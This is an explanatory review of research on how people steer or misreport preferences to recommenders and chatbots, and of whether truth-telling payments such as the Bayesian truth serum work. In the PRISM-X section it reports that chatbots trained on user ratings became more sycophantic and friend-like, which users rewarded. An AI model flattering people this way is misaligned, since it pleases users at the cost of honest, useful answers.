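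A platform can make teaching cheaper by adding a button that lets users signal disinterest at a small cost, such as an extra click. Suppose pressing it costs the listener 1. She can now identify herself by pressing the button and still accept the singer just under half the time. She can't accept more often than that, because the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and the algorithm would go on suggesting the singer even if it knew her preference. Identifying herself now costs her about 5 on average instead of 8, and the minimum horizon falls to:

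(10 − (8 × 10/20 − 1)) / (10 − 8) = 3.5

The less effort the button takes to use, the shorter the horizon she needs, down to 3 in this example. This supports making a "not interested" button quick to find and press.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mostly reassures a client may keep her talking longer while delaying her progress. To steer it, she must be willing to turn down conversations that feel good.

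The paper doesn't test its model on real users. The model assumes that users know how much each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies. It also assumes that users have a good deal of self-control. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user can't stop while each video hooks her, whereas Shirali treats the whole binge as one item and lets system 2 refuse the next binge. On a feed that plays automatically, a user may not manage to refuse when refusing would give the algorithm the most information.

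### Inferring the motive

A system could also try to work out why a person's behaviour conflicts with her aims. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that copied her behaviour would do more of her homework. Their system instead looks for connections between many observations. It might infer that she has too many commitments and block out study time in her calendar.

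In one test, an assistant based on this method observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days. Its actions met people's underlying needs better than those of an assistant without these inferences, and scored about the same on immediate usefulness. In a separate test, the inferences scored much higher for depth than an earlier method's (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). These results are promising, but the study was small. A deep explanation can also be wrong, and a user who wants a particular kind of help has a reason to confirm whichever explanation would get it for her.

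### Asking for 80 per cent to get 50

An honest ideal can turn into a strategic label when a system tries to compromise between what people say and what they do. Suppose a user wants 50 per cent of her recommendations to be documentaries, but only 20 per cent of her clicks go to them. The system averages the two numbers. If she states her real ideal, she gets 35 per cent. To get 50, she has to state 80:

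(80 + 20) / 2 = 50

The system now records a gap of 60 points between her words and her clicks, although the real gap is 30. A developer might conclude that stated ideals are unrealistic and reduce their weight to a quarter. She would then get only 40 per cent even if she asked for 100. Another user who really wants 80 per cent and clicks on 20 gives the system the same two numbers, so the developer can't correct for her exaggeration without also ignoring part of his honest request.

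The system could remove her motive to exaggerate by letting the stated share set the mix and using clicks only to choose titles within each genre. If she asks for 50 per cent, she gets 50 per cent. But her clicks then can't correct the mix, so if she ignores most of the documentaries, her honest answer may have given her a worse feed.

A user might also say 80 because she wants to look cultured or because she is deceiving herself. Two changes to the question would help to tell these motives apart:

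| Why she says 80 | What she thinks she wants | Her answer if the system ignored it | Her answer if nobody else could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offset her clicks | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| To look cultured | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| She is deceiving herself | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Only the user who wants to offset her clicks is misreporting strategically. The user who wants to look cultured also gives a false answer, but to impress people rather than to change her feed. The self-deceived user reports what she believes. Netflix's documentary ratings could have come from any of these kinds of user, or from people who honestly admired good films, and we can't tell which from viewing records alone.

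### Could a payment settle which answer is honest?

A payment for honesty could get the strategic user to lower her answer from 80 to 50 if she valued the money more than the extra documentaries. It wouldn't change the self-deceived user's answer, because she already believes it.

Paying people to answer truthfully could not resolve the conflict between their ideals and their behaviour. The same person can truthfully say "I would like half my recommendations to be documentaries" and "I would rather watch a comedy tonight". Payment can encourage a true answer about either preference, but the platform has to choose which one to ask about.

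The platform could instead ask what share of her viewing will be documentaries next month and check her answer against the record. A proper scoring rule would then reward an accurate forecast, as long as the payment was too small to make her change her viewing to match her forecast. She might honestly answer 20 per cent, which would show what she expects to watch but not necessarily what she would like to watch.

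Asking her to spend money has a similar problem. On Sunday she might pay a dollar to hide comedies during the week, and on Wednesday she might pay two dollars to get them back. Both payments could be sincere. If the platform honours the first and refuses the second, it favours her Sunday plan over her Wednesday choice. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same choice by assumption when they treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. A payment rule would need a similar assumption to count only one of her payments as honest.

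## How many users adapt their labels, and by how much

Users who have good reasons to mislead a recommender may still not bother. Platforms can't easily find out how many users do it, because they see clicks but not the reasons behind them. If a music recommender's new algorithm gets more likes, users may prefer its songs, or they may be pressing the button more often to steer the algorithm towards different ones.

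### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by building a music player that, whatever the listener did, chose songs at random from 196 popular tracks in 16 genres. They recruited 750 people online and excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, leaving 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song.

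Only the instructions varied. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new artists to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would learn what music the general population likes. In the first session, everyone was to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, each participant got one of three instructions at random:

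- Carry on as you would on Spotify or Pandora.
- The algorithm will now pay more attention to your likes and dislikes.
- The algorithm will now pay more attention to how long you spend on each song.

This gives a 3-by-2 design with six groups. Since all six heard songs from the same random selection, any difference between them beyond chance must come from the instructions.

People who heard that likes count rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who heard that listening time counts rated 6.4. Compared with no new information, the first instruction added 2.9 ratings and the second removed 3.0. The promise of personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on controls such as pause and back.

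The promise also cut the time people spent on each song by roughly a fifth, which makes the 3.6 extra ratings harder to interpret. Someone who skips sooner hears more songs in five minutes and so has more chances to rate one. Cen and colleagues also analysed the share of songs that people rated. Converted into percentages, their estimates for the three instructions are about:

| Instruction | Share of songs rated |
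|---|---|
| Likes count | 65% |
| No new information | 52% |
| Listening time counts | 39% |

The promise raised the share only from about 50 to 54 per cent, which could be due to chance. So telling people what counts changed how readily they rated a song, while the promise may mostly have made them go through songs faster.

Average listening time was about the same under all three instructions. This isn't strong evidence against strategy, because a listener signaling with her time would stay longer on some songs and leave others sooner, which needn't change the average. Listening times varied more among people who were told that these times counted, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

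Age made little consistent difference. The researchers had planned to look at people under 25 but had only 72, so they split the sample at 35. Both age groups responded to the instructions and to the promise. The one clear difference was that the promise added 5.6 quick skips among younger people and 1.3 among older ones. How often people used music services may matter more. The promise added 4.7 ratings among frequent users and 1.5 among the rest, which fits the idea that people adapt more when they care more about the recommendations. But the researchers compared many subgroups, and a few such differences could arise by chance.

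### From averages to a number of people

An average can rise because everyone changes a little or because a few people change a lot. Cen and colleagues say their design can't show how many participants strategised. But it does allow a rough estimate of the minimum number who responded to the instructions.

Among people told that likes count, 4 per cent rated one song or none, compared with 23 per cent of those told that listening time counts. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. So at least about 19 per cent of participants would have rated more than one song under the first instruction but not under the second. The share who changed how many songs they rated is probably much higher, since this calculation misses people who would have gone from, say, twelve ratings to seven.

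By the same reasoning, the promise of recommendations changed how many songs at least about 11 per cent of people rated. Without the promise, 52 per cent rated five songs or fewer, and with it 41 per cent did. About 15 per cent rated one song or none either way, but the promise raised the share who rated more than twenty from 6 to 17 per cent. It seems to have encouraged people who were already using the buttons.

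After the experiment, 53 per cent of participants said they had "probably" or "definitely" changed how they interacted between sessions. But the paper's regression implies that about 40 per cent of people who got no new information said the same, perhaps because they had got used to the player. The likes instruction raised that share by 23 percentage points and the listening-time instruction by 16.

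People also seem to be unreliable at reporting their own behaviour. Among those who said they hadn't changed their behaviour, the likes instruction still added 2.1 ratings and the listening-time instruction removed 3.4. These effects were not clearly different from those on people who said they had changed.

### Strategy or helpfulness?

Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Someone who hears that an algorithm uses likes may take this as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues give three arguments that demand effects can't explain their results.

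One is that the promise of recommendations changed people's behaviour even though it didn't mention a button, and each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose. This is a fair point, but the description that came with the promise said the researchers were testing an algorithm that would try to learn the participant's tastes. A helpful person might give such an algorithm plenty to learn from even if she didn't care what it recommended.

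They also point out that people changed behaviour that their instructions didn't mention, which seems to be their best argument. The listening-time instruction didn't mention likes, yet ratings fell by 3.0. Participants who were only following instructions would have changed how long they listened but not their ratings. The other example, a change in how much listening times varied among people who heard about likes, is weaker. They call this change significant, but their own results again give p = 0.06.

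Their last argument is that the promise affected younger and older people differently, which a demand effect shouldn't do. They describe the two groups as responding in opposite ways, but on average both groups gave more ratings and made more quick skips. Only the difference in skips was statistically clear. A demand effect could also vary with age, because younger and older people may try to be helpful in different ways.

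One result surprised Cen and colleagues and gives more reason for doubt. In the theory behind the experiment, people adapt their labels because they expect better recommendations later. Participants who expected no such benefit should therefore have cared less about what the algorithm counted, but they responded to the instructions about as strongly as the others. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who strategise on real platforms may do so out of habit, even when they gain nothing by it. That is plausible, but participants who were trying to be helpful would produce the same pattern.

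The experiment was too small to settle this. The promise changed the effect of the likes instruction on ratings by an estimated −3 per cent, with a margin of error running from about −33 to +40 per cent. Helpfulness probably explains some of the gap between 6.4 and 11.7 ratings, but it doesn't easily explain why people stopped using a button that nobody had mentioned.

### More labels are not false labels

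A person who rates 12 songs instead of 6 may be honest about all 12, so she can be strategic by Cen and colleagues' definition without misreporting anything. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the labels were false, because they had no independent measure of what anyone thought of a song. Their main results also combine likes and dislikes, so a reader can't tell whether the instructions changed the balance between them.

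Honest labels can still mislead a platform if people supply them at different rates. Suppose a listener enjoys 60 per cent of the songs she hears and is equally likely to rate the ones she enjoys and the ones she doesn't. She would mark 39 in every 100 songs as liked if she rated 65 per cent of them, but only about 23 if she rated 39 per cent. Her taste would seem to have changed a great deal if the service counted every unrated song as one she didn't enjoy. Counting only the songs she rated would give 60 per cent both times.

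To measure misreporting itself, the researchers would need a second rating that participants believed had no effect on their recommendations. They could ask for it once the recommendations were final and compare it with the label each person gave during the session. Even then, some people might repeat their earlier answers to look consistent.

### What users say they do on real platforms

In the same study, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. They had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent of people as clearly strategising, 28 per cent as not strategising and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave two examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted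 people to agree.

Some of the answers describe clear misreports. One YouTube user clicks "like" on videos they don't like and "dislike" on videos they do, to stop the algorithm from pigeonholing them. Another person doesn't give a thumbs-up to songs they enjoy, so that similar artists don't fill their feed. But other people browse in private mode or keep several accounts, which mostly withholds or separates information without giving a false label.

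Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60 per cent said they did something to curate their feeds. Their methods included watching more of what they wanted to see (21 per cent) and giving explicit feedback such as likes and follows (17 per cent). Both methods can be honest, but a few people said they watched videos they didn't like so that TikTok would keep showing them that kind of content.

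The survey also asked what people would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. This is close to asking how they would behave if their labels had no consequences, so it is a better guide to misreporting. About 30 per cent said they would behave differently:

- Ten people would watch things they didn't want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos.
- Nine would watch things they now avoid because they don't want them to clog their feeds.
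- Nine would explore more new topics.

The nine people who feared clogged feeds are most like the listener who skips a song she enjoys. Those who avoid embarrassing videos also hide their tastes, but for privacy. Another 59 people said nothing would change, and 14 of them explained that they didn't want to lose personalisation. TikTok hadn't offered any of them the feature, so all these answers are predictions and may not match what people would do.

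Haupt and colleagues also asked people to imagine wanting more sports in their feeds and to choose what they would watch to get it. Most picked videos about beard-cutting or weight loss. More than half explained such choices by saying that some content is traditionally for men or for women. People who did this on TikTok would give it false evidence of an interest in beards. However, the survey offered only a few options, and real users could just search for sports.

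A later survey, reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, had similar results. Of the 100 Americans surveyed in May 2025, 92 believed that their interactions affected their own recommendations, and 57 believed that they affected other people's. To change their own recommendations, 68 had deliberately interacted with an item and 62 had avoided one. The 68 would include someone who liked a song she loves to get more songs like it.

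| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Strategising on real platforms | 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Curating their TikTok feed | Nearly 60% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Would behave differently in a private mode | About 30% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | Interacting to see more of something | 68% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | Avoiding an item to see less of it | 62% |

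The surveys agree that deliberate steering is common, and they are unlikely to all be wrong about that. But the participants answer online surveys for money and may think about algorithms more than most users do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked a larger group of 591 people about strategic behaviour, but it also recruited them from a survey site and relied on their descriptions of their own behaviour.

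The survey percentages also count users rather than labels, so a platform can't work out from them how many of its labels are false. If everyone supplies the same number of labels and 47 per cent of users misreport one in 50, less than 1 per cent of all labels are false, but if those users misreport one in five, more than 9 per cent are. On most topics, a platform could probably ignore the first error rate but not the second.

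### Running platforms and AI assistants

Labels produced by something other than users' tastes can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment with a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign prompted users to behave differently, and the recommender learned from this behaviour and changed their feeds. This unintentionally made the platform more engaging, even after the campaign had ended.

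These users were responding to a campaign and weren't trying to train the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't measure how common strategic labels are. It does suggest that a recommender can keep responding to unusual behaviour after the reason for it has gone. If a user skips ballads for a week to get more punk, the effect might last longer than she wanted.

Cen and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to higher-stakes settings such as news and online job markets. They expect strategic behaviour to be more common on TikTok than on music services, because TikTok users are more aware of the algorithm. Neither their experiment nor the surveys measure whether users of AI assistants know that ratings, saved memories or profiles can shape the answers they get, or whether they adapt to this. The experiment and surveys also don't cover medical triage forms, where a patient might overstate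 her pain to see a doctor sooner.

The results for music are a poor guide to those numbers. A listener finds out within a few songs whether a skip has worked, while someone who rates a chatbot's answer may never see any effect. This could discourage her from steering, or leave her with a mistaken theory she never has reason to give up.

Researchers could measure this by adapting the music-player design. They could show everyone the same chatbot answers, then tell one group that their ratings will change only their own assistant, a second group that their ratings will change the model for all users, and a third group nothing about how their ratings will be used. If they also collected ratings that participants knew the developer would never see, they could count both the false labels and the people who gave them.

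## Whether people are better served by their stated ideals or their behaviour

Models of inner conflict can't show whether users are better off when a platform follows their stated ideals or their behaviour, but researchers have begun to test this on real people.

### Articles people ideally wanted to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict people's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from their read-now and save-for-later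 answers about the other 42.

The researchers preregistered the main experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The 6,488 new participants gave only the read-now and save-for-later answers. They did not state their ideals, so they could not exaggerate them. Each participant then received one recommendation, which was either the article the models predicted she would actually most want to read, the one they predicted she would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

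The two models often chose the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they chose different ones. Most answers were on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
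| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal article less but felt better off for having read it. Khambatta and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 11 differences. They also expected the actual-preference group to be keener to read similar articles in future, but the data did not support this.

The choice to read an article differed somewhat from a click on a real platform, because everyone had to read something and people who turned down the recommendation expected a random article from the set of ten. Given that choice, 60 per cent of those offered their ideal article preferred a random one, as did 48 per cent of those offered the article they supposedly wanted most. Everyone was then given the recommended article to read anyway, so the researchers could compare reactions across the whole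 group, including the people who had turned it down.

The comparison may have favoured ideals. The researchers checked their models on 448 people from the training study for whom the two recommendations differed. On average, these people rated the ideal article much higher than the other one for ideal preference (65 against 50) and only slightly lower for actual preference (52 against 57). They therefore gave up little of what they actually wanted by following their ideals, but people could give up more on a platform where ideal and actual preferences conflict more sharply.

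The outcomes are also short-term and mostly self-reported. Each person judged a single article, and nobody had to pay the $2.19. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance will probably say that an article on it made her better off, even if she never saves any money. The experiment is good evidence of how people feel just after reading, but not of how they would feel after a month of such recommendations.

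### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

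Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. Time spent therefore seems a poor guide to what users say they want from political content, though both rating differences are small.

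Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user said they most wanted, out of about 20 available. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that followed users' stated wishes might therefore show them even less of what their opponents think.

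The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of them. It also never ran as a real feed, so it can't show whether users would have been happier with it. In a longer experiment with two months of posts and weekly surveys (Northwestern University, 2026), a feed that favoured constructive posts and ranked toxic ones lower reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. But it followed the researchers' idea of a good feed rather than each user's own ideals.

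### Stated priorities and ratings of chatbot answers

Researchers studying chatbots usually compare the priorities people state in general with the ratings they give to particular answers. Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. The project recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

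Participants first rated how important they found it for an AI's answers to be, for example, factual, creative or safe. Then, in each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model handled the rest of the conversation, so participants had little reason to give their top rating to an answer they didn't like.

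Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 people and covering 21 models. They tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave more credit to answers that had more of it. The result depended on how they measured the attribute. The table shows roughly how many more rating points people gave for one extra standard deviation of an attribute when their priority for it was one standard deviation higher:

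| How the researchers measured the attribute | Extra points |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, chosen to match the survey question | 0.00 |
| The mix of 12 text features that best predicted readers' impressions | 0.33 |
| Other participants' average impression of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

Most of the single features were poor measures of what readers noticed. For instance, the researchers measured how factual and informative an answer was by counting numbers and capitalised words. This count was almost unrelated to whether participants found an answer factual, although they tended to find longer answers more factual. The 0.00 may therefore reflect bad measures more than poor self-knowledge.

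The last measure used readers' own impressions. People who cared relatively more about an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. The link disappeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu paired each priority with impressions of a different attribute, so it can't be explained only by some models being better at everything. But averaging many people's impressions removes noise, which could account for part of the improvement.

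The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points. People's relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their written feedback did. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, and those who more often asked for longer answers rewarded it more. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Oddly, requests in the same conversation showed no clear link.

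The requests were probably more informative because they named the feature the researchers measured, such as length. A wish for factual answers affects ratings only through what seems factual to the reader. A direct survey question about length might have worked just as well. The researchers' software detected only about a fifth of the requests, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

### How much personal information helps

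A developer can only make use of differences in what people want if it can predict them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu started with a pooled model, trained on many people's ratings, that correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding personal information, such as feedback from the person's other conversations, raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a more flexible pooled model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

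The statistical models showed stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length. But the median participant had only six conversations, and estimates of participants' tastes from one half of their conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation by inviting 530 PRISM participants back two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

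| Model | How often people preferred its first reply | Average rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written profile of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and the personal component added only about 1.5 points out of 100. The poor result for written profiles is weak evidence against following stated ideals, because some profiles contained only demographic details, and the models that used them gave shorter replies, which explains much of their disadvantage.

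The participants' ideals seemed fairly stable. When shown the descriptions of a good AI they had written in 2023, 92 per cent said these still reflected their preferences. But people easily agree with their own words, and 47 per cent edited the descriptions when they had the chance, mostly in small ways.

People's explicit judgments agreed with one another much better than with their behaviour. In 72 per cent of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their explicit favourite only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. Behaviour may be the less reliable label here, because someone might write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

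People can also honestly give high ratings to things that aren't good for them. The models trained on ratings were more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term consequences but did not measure them.

A study with more choices per person suggests that personal data can be more useful. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their tastes before showing them any passages, so that the passages wouldn't influence their answers. Each reader then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8 per cent accuracy, while a model of the majority's choices among three readers reached 67.7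 per cent. Readers' stated tastes were of little help in predicting their choices.

The 75.8 per cent figure may be too high. Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result, and each test covered only about ten choices. If they picked the best round separately for each test, a model that guessed at random in every round would score about 74 per cent. A real model's predictions change less between rounds, so the actual inflation should be smaller. But the majority model's tests covered about 200 pairs, so luck could raise its score much less, and part of the gap between 75.8 and 67.7 per cent may come from keeping the best round.

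*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 40 comparisons are enough to model a person's preferences usefully, but its test on PRISM covered only six people, chosen because they had each supplied more than 50 comparisons.

### Why a gap isn't evidence of lying

Participants in these studies had little to gain by misreporting, yet their statements often failed to match their behaviour. A developer who sees such a gap therefore can't conclude that users are gaming the system. There are at least three other explanations:

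- **Poor self-knowledge:** a user sincerely says she prefers short answers and doesn't realise that she rates long ones higher.
- **Measurement:** she does reward factual answers, but the developer counts capitalised words.
- **Aspiration:** she knows that she is drawn to celebrity gossip and would like to read something else.

The studies show that people's stated ideals often differ from their behaviour, and that following those ideals can make people feel better off just after reading an article. They also show that neither kind of label is a safe guide by itself, since stated wishes can narrow a political feed and honest ratings can reward flattery. None compared the results of weeks of recommendations based on people's own ideals with those of weeks based on their behaviour.

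Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment that would vary an answer's general qualities and its concrete features separately. Participants would first state their preferences about both, then rate more answers than PRISM's participants did. This would help separate poor self-knowledge from bad measurement, but separating aspiration and strategy as well would take a few more steps.

For example, researchers could prepare chatbot answers with the same content in several lengths. They would ask each participant whether she wants concise answers, what length she expects to rate highest and what length she would ideally get, and tell her that her replies won't affect anything. She would then rate many answers, and only after that learn that she can choose the length for her own assistant. Half the participants would get exactly the length they ask for, and the other half would get the average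 of that length and the one they had rated highest.

Only the averaging rule gives people a reason to exaggerate, like the user who asked for 80 per cent documentaries to get 50. Each explanation then predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the researchers would find |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Her wish for concise answers seems to conflict with her ratings, but the conflict disappears when they ask about and measure word counts |
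| Poor self-knowledge | She expects to rate one length highest but rates another highest |
| Aspiration | She predicts her ratings correctly but names a different length as her ideal |
| Strategy | People under the averaging rule ask for lengths further from their ratings than people whose requests the assistant follows exactly |

The researchers could then randomly assign participants to spend two months with either their ideal length or the length they rated highest, to find out which label serves people better. They would need outcomes that don't repeat one of the labels, such as how quickly people finish their work with the assistant and how many mistakes they make.

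## Whether truth-telling payments work on real respondents

Proofs that honest answers earn more assume that respondents believe this or can work it out. Most experiments on these payments test the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Far fewer test peer prediction, which scores each report against someone else's. Researchers need to spot false answers, which is hard with opinions, so one approach is to ask about things that don't exist.

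### Claims to recognise invented things

Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognised on a list that included historical names and scientific terms. A third of the items were invented. The first experiment had 133 participants and the second 117. Each compared ordinary pay with the serum, with extra pay for every item a person claimed to recognise (10 cents in the first experiment, 25 in the second), and with both together. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

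| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 20% | 24% |
| Extra pay for each claim | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and extra pay for each claim | 14% | 16% |

Extra pay at least doubled the false claims, and the serum more than cancelled this increase. People in the serum groups still claimed nearly as many real items as people on ordinary pay, so they weren't saying no to everything.

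The payments for honesty were larger than the payments for lying. In the first experiment, the top-scoring third of the serum group won $25 each, so a place in the contest was worth $8.33 on average. Someone who claimed every item would have gained only about $4.17 more than someone who answered honestly.

Some of the false claims were honest mistakes. In the second experiment, 43 per cent of the serum group said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, an invented sequel to two real films. In the first experiment, people in the serum groups spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, so some of the improvement probably came from people answering more carefully.

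Weaver and Prelec also calculated what the serum would have paid the group that received only the extra pay for claims in the first experiment. Claiming an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.08 for not claiming it. A developer who introduced the serum among users who already exaggerated might therefore reward them for exaggerating.

### The promise and the payments

Weaver and Prelec told the serum groups that a method invented by an MIT professor and published in *Science* would reward them for telling the truth, but didn't explain the formula. In the first experiment, people saw no scores until the end, so they could respond only to the promise of a reward.

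In the second experiment, people in the serum groups saw how much each answer paid after every item. Among those who also earned extra for each claim, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items, which suggests they were learning from the payments.

A third experiment dropped the promise. The researchers told 27 people that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, without explaining how or asking for honesty. Overall, these people claimed to recognise 19 per cent of the invented items. By the last quarter of the survey, they made fewer false claims than the second experiment's serum group, although that difference could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that the payments can teach people to be honest, but the sample was small and the comparison groups came from a different experiment.

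A fourth experiment compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. The serum group claimed to recognise 21 per cent of the invented items, and the oath group 52 per cent. No group went without both the serum and the oath, so the experiment can't show whether the oath helped.

The fifth experiment was about a public good. Weaver and Prelec had 114 people vote on whether each participant should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American agency that funds arts projects. In one group the vote was binding, so the majority decided whether everyone donated the $4 or received it as a bonus. The other votes were hypothetical.

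| Group | Voted to donate |
|---|---|
| Binding vote | 44% |
| Hypothetical vote | 76% |
| Hypothetical vote with the serum | 47% |
| Hypothetical vote with the serum, after practice on another task | 50% |

Weaver and Prelec conclude that the serum eliminated the usual overstatement. The serum probably reduced it, but a typical group had fewer than 30 people, so the 3-point gap between 47 and 44 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 26 points.

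In both serum groups, a vote to donate scored higher than a vote against, so the scores favoured the answer that people usually overstate. Nobody could see the scores before voting, so the promise that honesty would pay seems a more likely cause of the change.

Barrage and Lee (2010) had already tried the Bayesian truth serum on what people say they would pay for public goods. According to Weaver and Prelec, they found that it only partly stopped people from overstating these amounts unless people first saw a demonstration of the method. This also suggests it matters whether people trust the promise that honest answers earn more.

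### Coins, dice and prices

Researchers can measure lying in a group without identifying individual liars if they know how honest answers would be distributed. For *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues recruited 3,854 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported.

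Honest reports would have been about 50 per cent tails, but the control group reported 43 per cent. The researchers told the other group that an algorithm developed at MIT would score how truthful they were, and that the top-scoring third would get 50 cents. This group reported 47 per cent tails, so its excess of heads was a little over half smaller than the control group's.

But the proof behind the serum doesn't cover coin flips, because each person's flip is independent of everyone else's. If everyone else were honest, heads and tails would both score about zero, and falsely reporting heads would still earn an extra cent, so the theory can't explain the improvement. People may have feared that the algorithm would catch them. Frank and colleagues call this version of the serum "BTS intimidation" and admit that "the threat of an angry god" might work as well.

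In a second experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher rolls. Two groups heard about the algorithm, and one of them also saw the current score for each number while reporting. Both were more honest than the control group, but all three groups still reported totals that were too high. Seeing the scores didn't make the reports significantly more honest. Frank and colleagues also tested whether the extra money could explain their results, but raising the control group's pay to match didn't make it more honest.

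In a third experiment, 1,904 people chose how much they would be paid, from 10 cents to a dollar, for answering 20 questions about state capitals. Fewer people in the serum groups asked for the full dollar. Those who could see the scores were also more likely to ask for 80 cents and less likely to ask for 50. Frank and colleagues take these changes as a sign of better answers, but nobody knows what the honest prices were. A respondent who sees the scores before choosing can also pick whichever price scores best.

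### Confessions and opinions

When researchers ask about past behaviour or opinions, they usually have to assume which answers are more honest. Weaver and Prelec mention an encouraging early survey in which more than 2,000 psychologists at American universities reported anonymously whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. One group learned that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful they were, as measured by the Bayesian truth serum. The researchers didn't explain the formula but linked to Prelec's article. The control group heard only that there would be a donation.

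The serum group was more likely to admit stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted (23 against 16 per cent) and claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding (35 against 27 per cent). Given the number of comparisons, the other eight differences could have been due to chance. Few psychologists have a reason to confess to something they didn't do, so the two increases probably reflect more honesty.

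Two later tests found no such benefit. Both were registered reports, so reviewers approved the plans before the researchers collected the data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen planned for 700 British participants, who rated their agreement with seven items on subjects such as torture, nudging and determinism. Schoenegger had previously found that the serum changed people's answers to these items. This time, the serum group's answers didn't differ significantly from those of people paid just for finishing.

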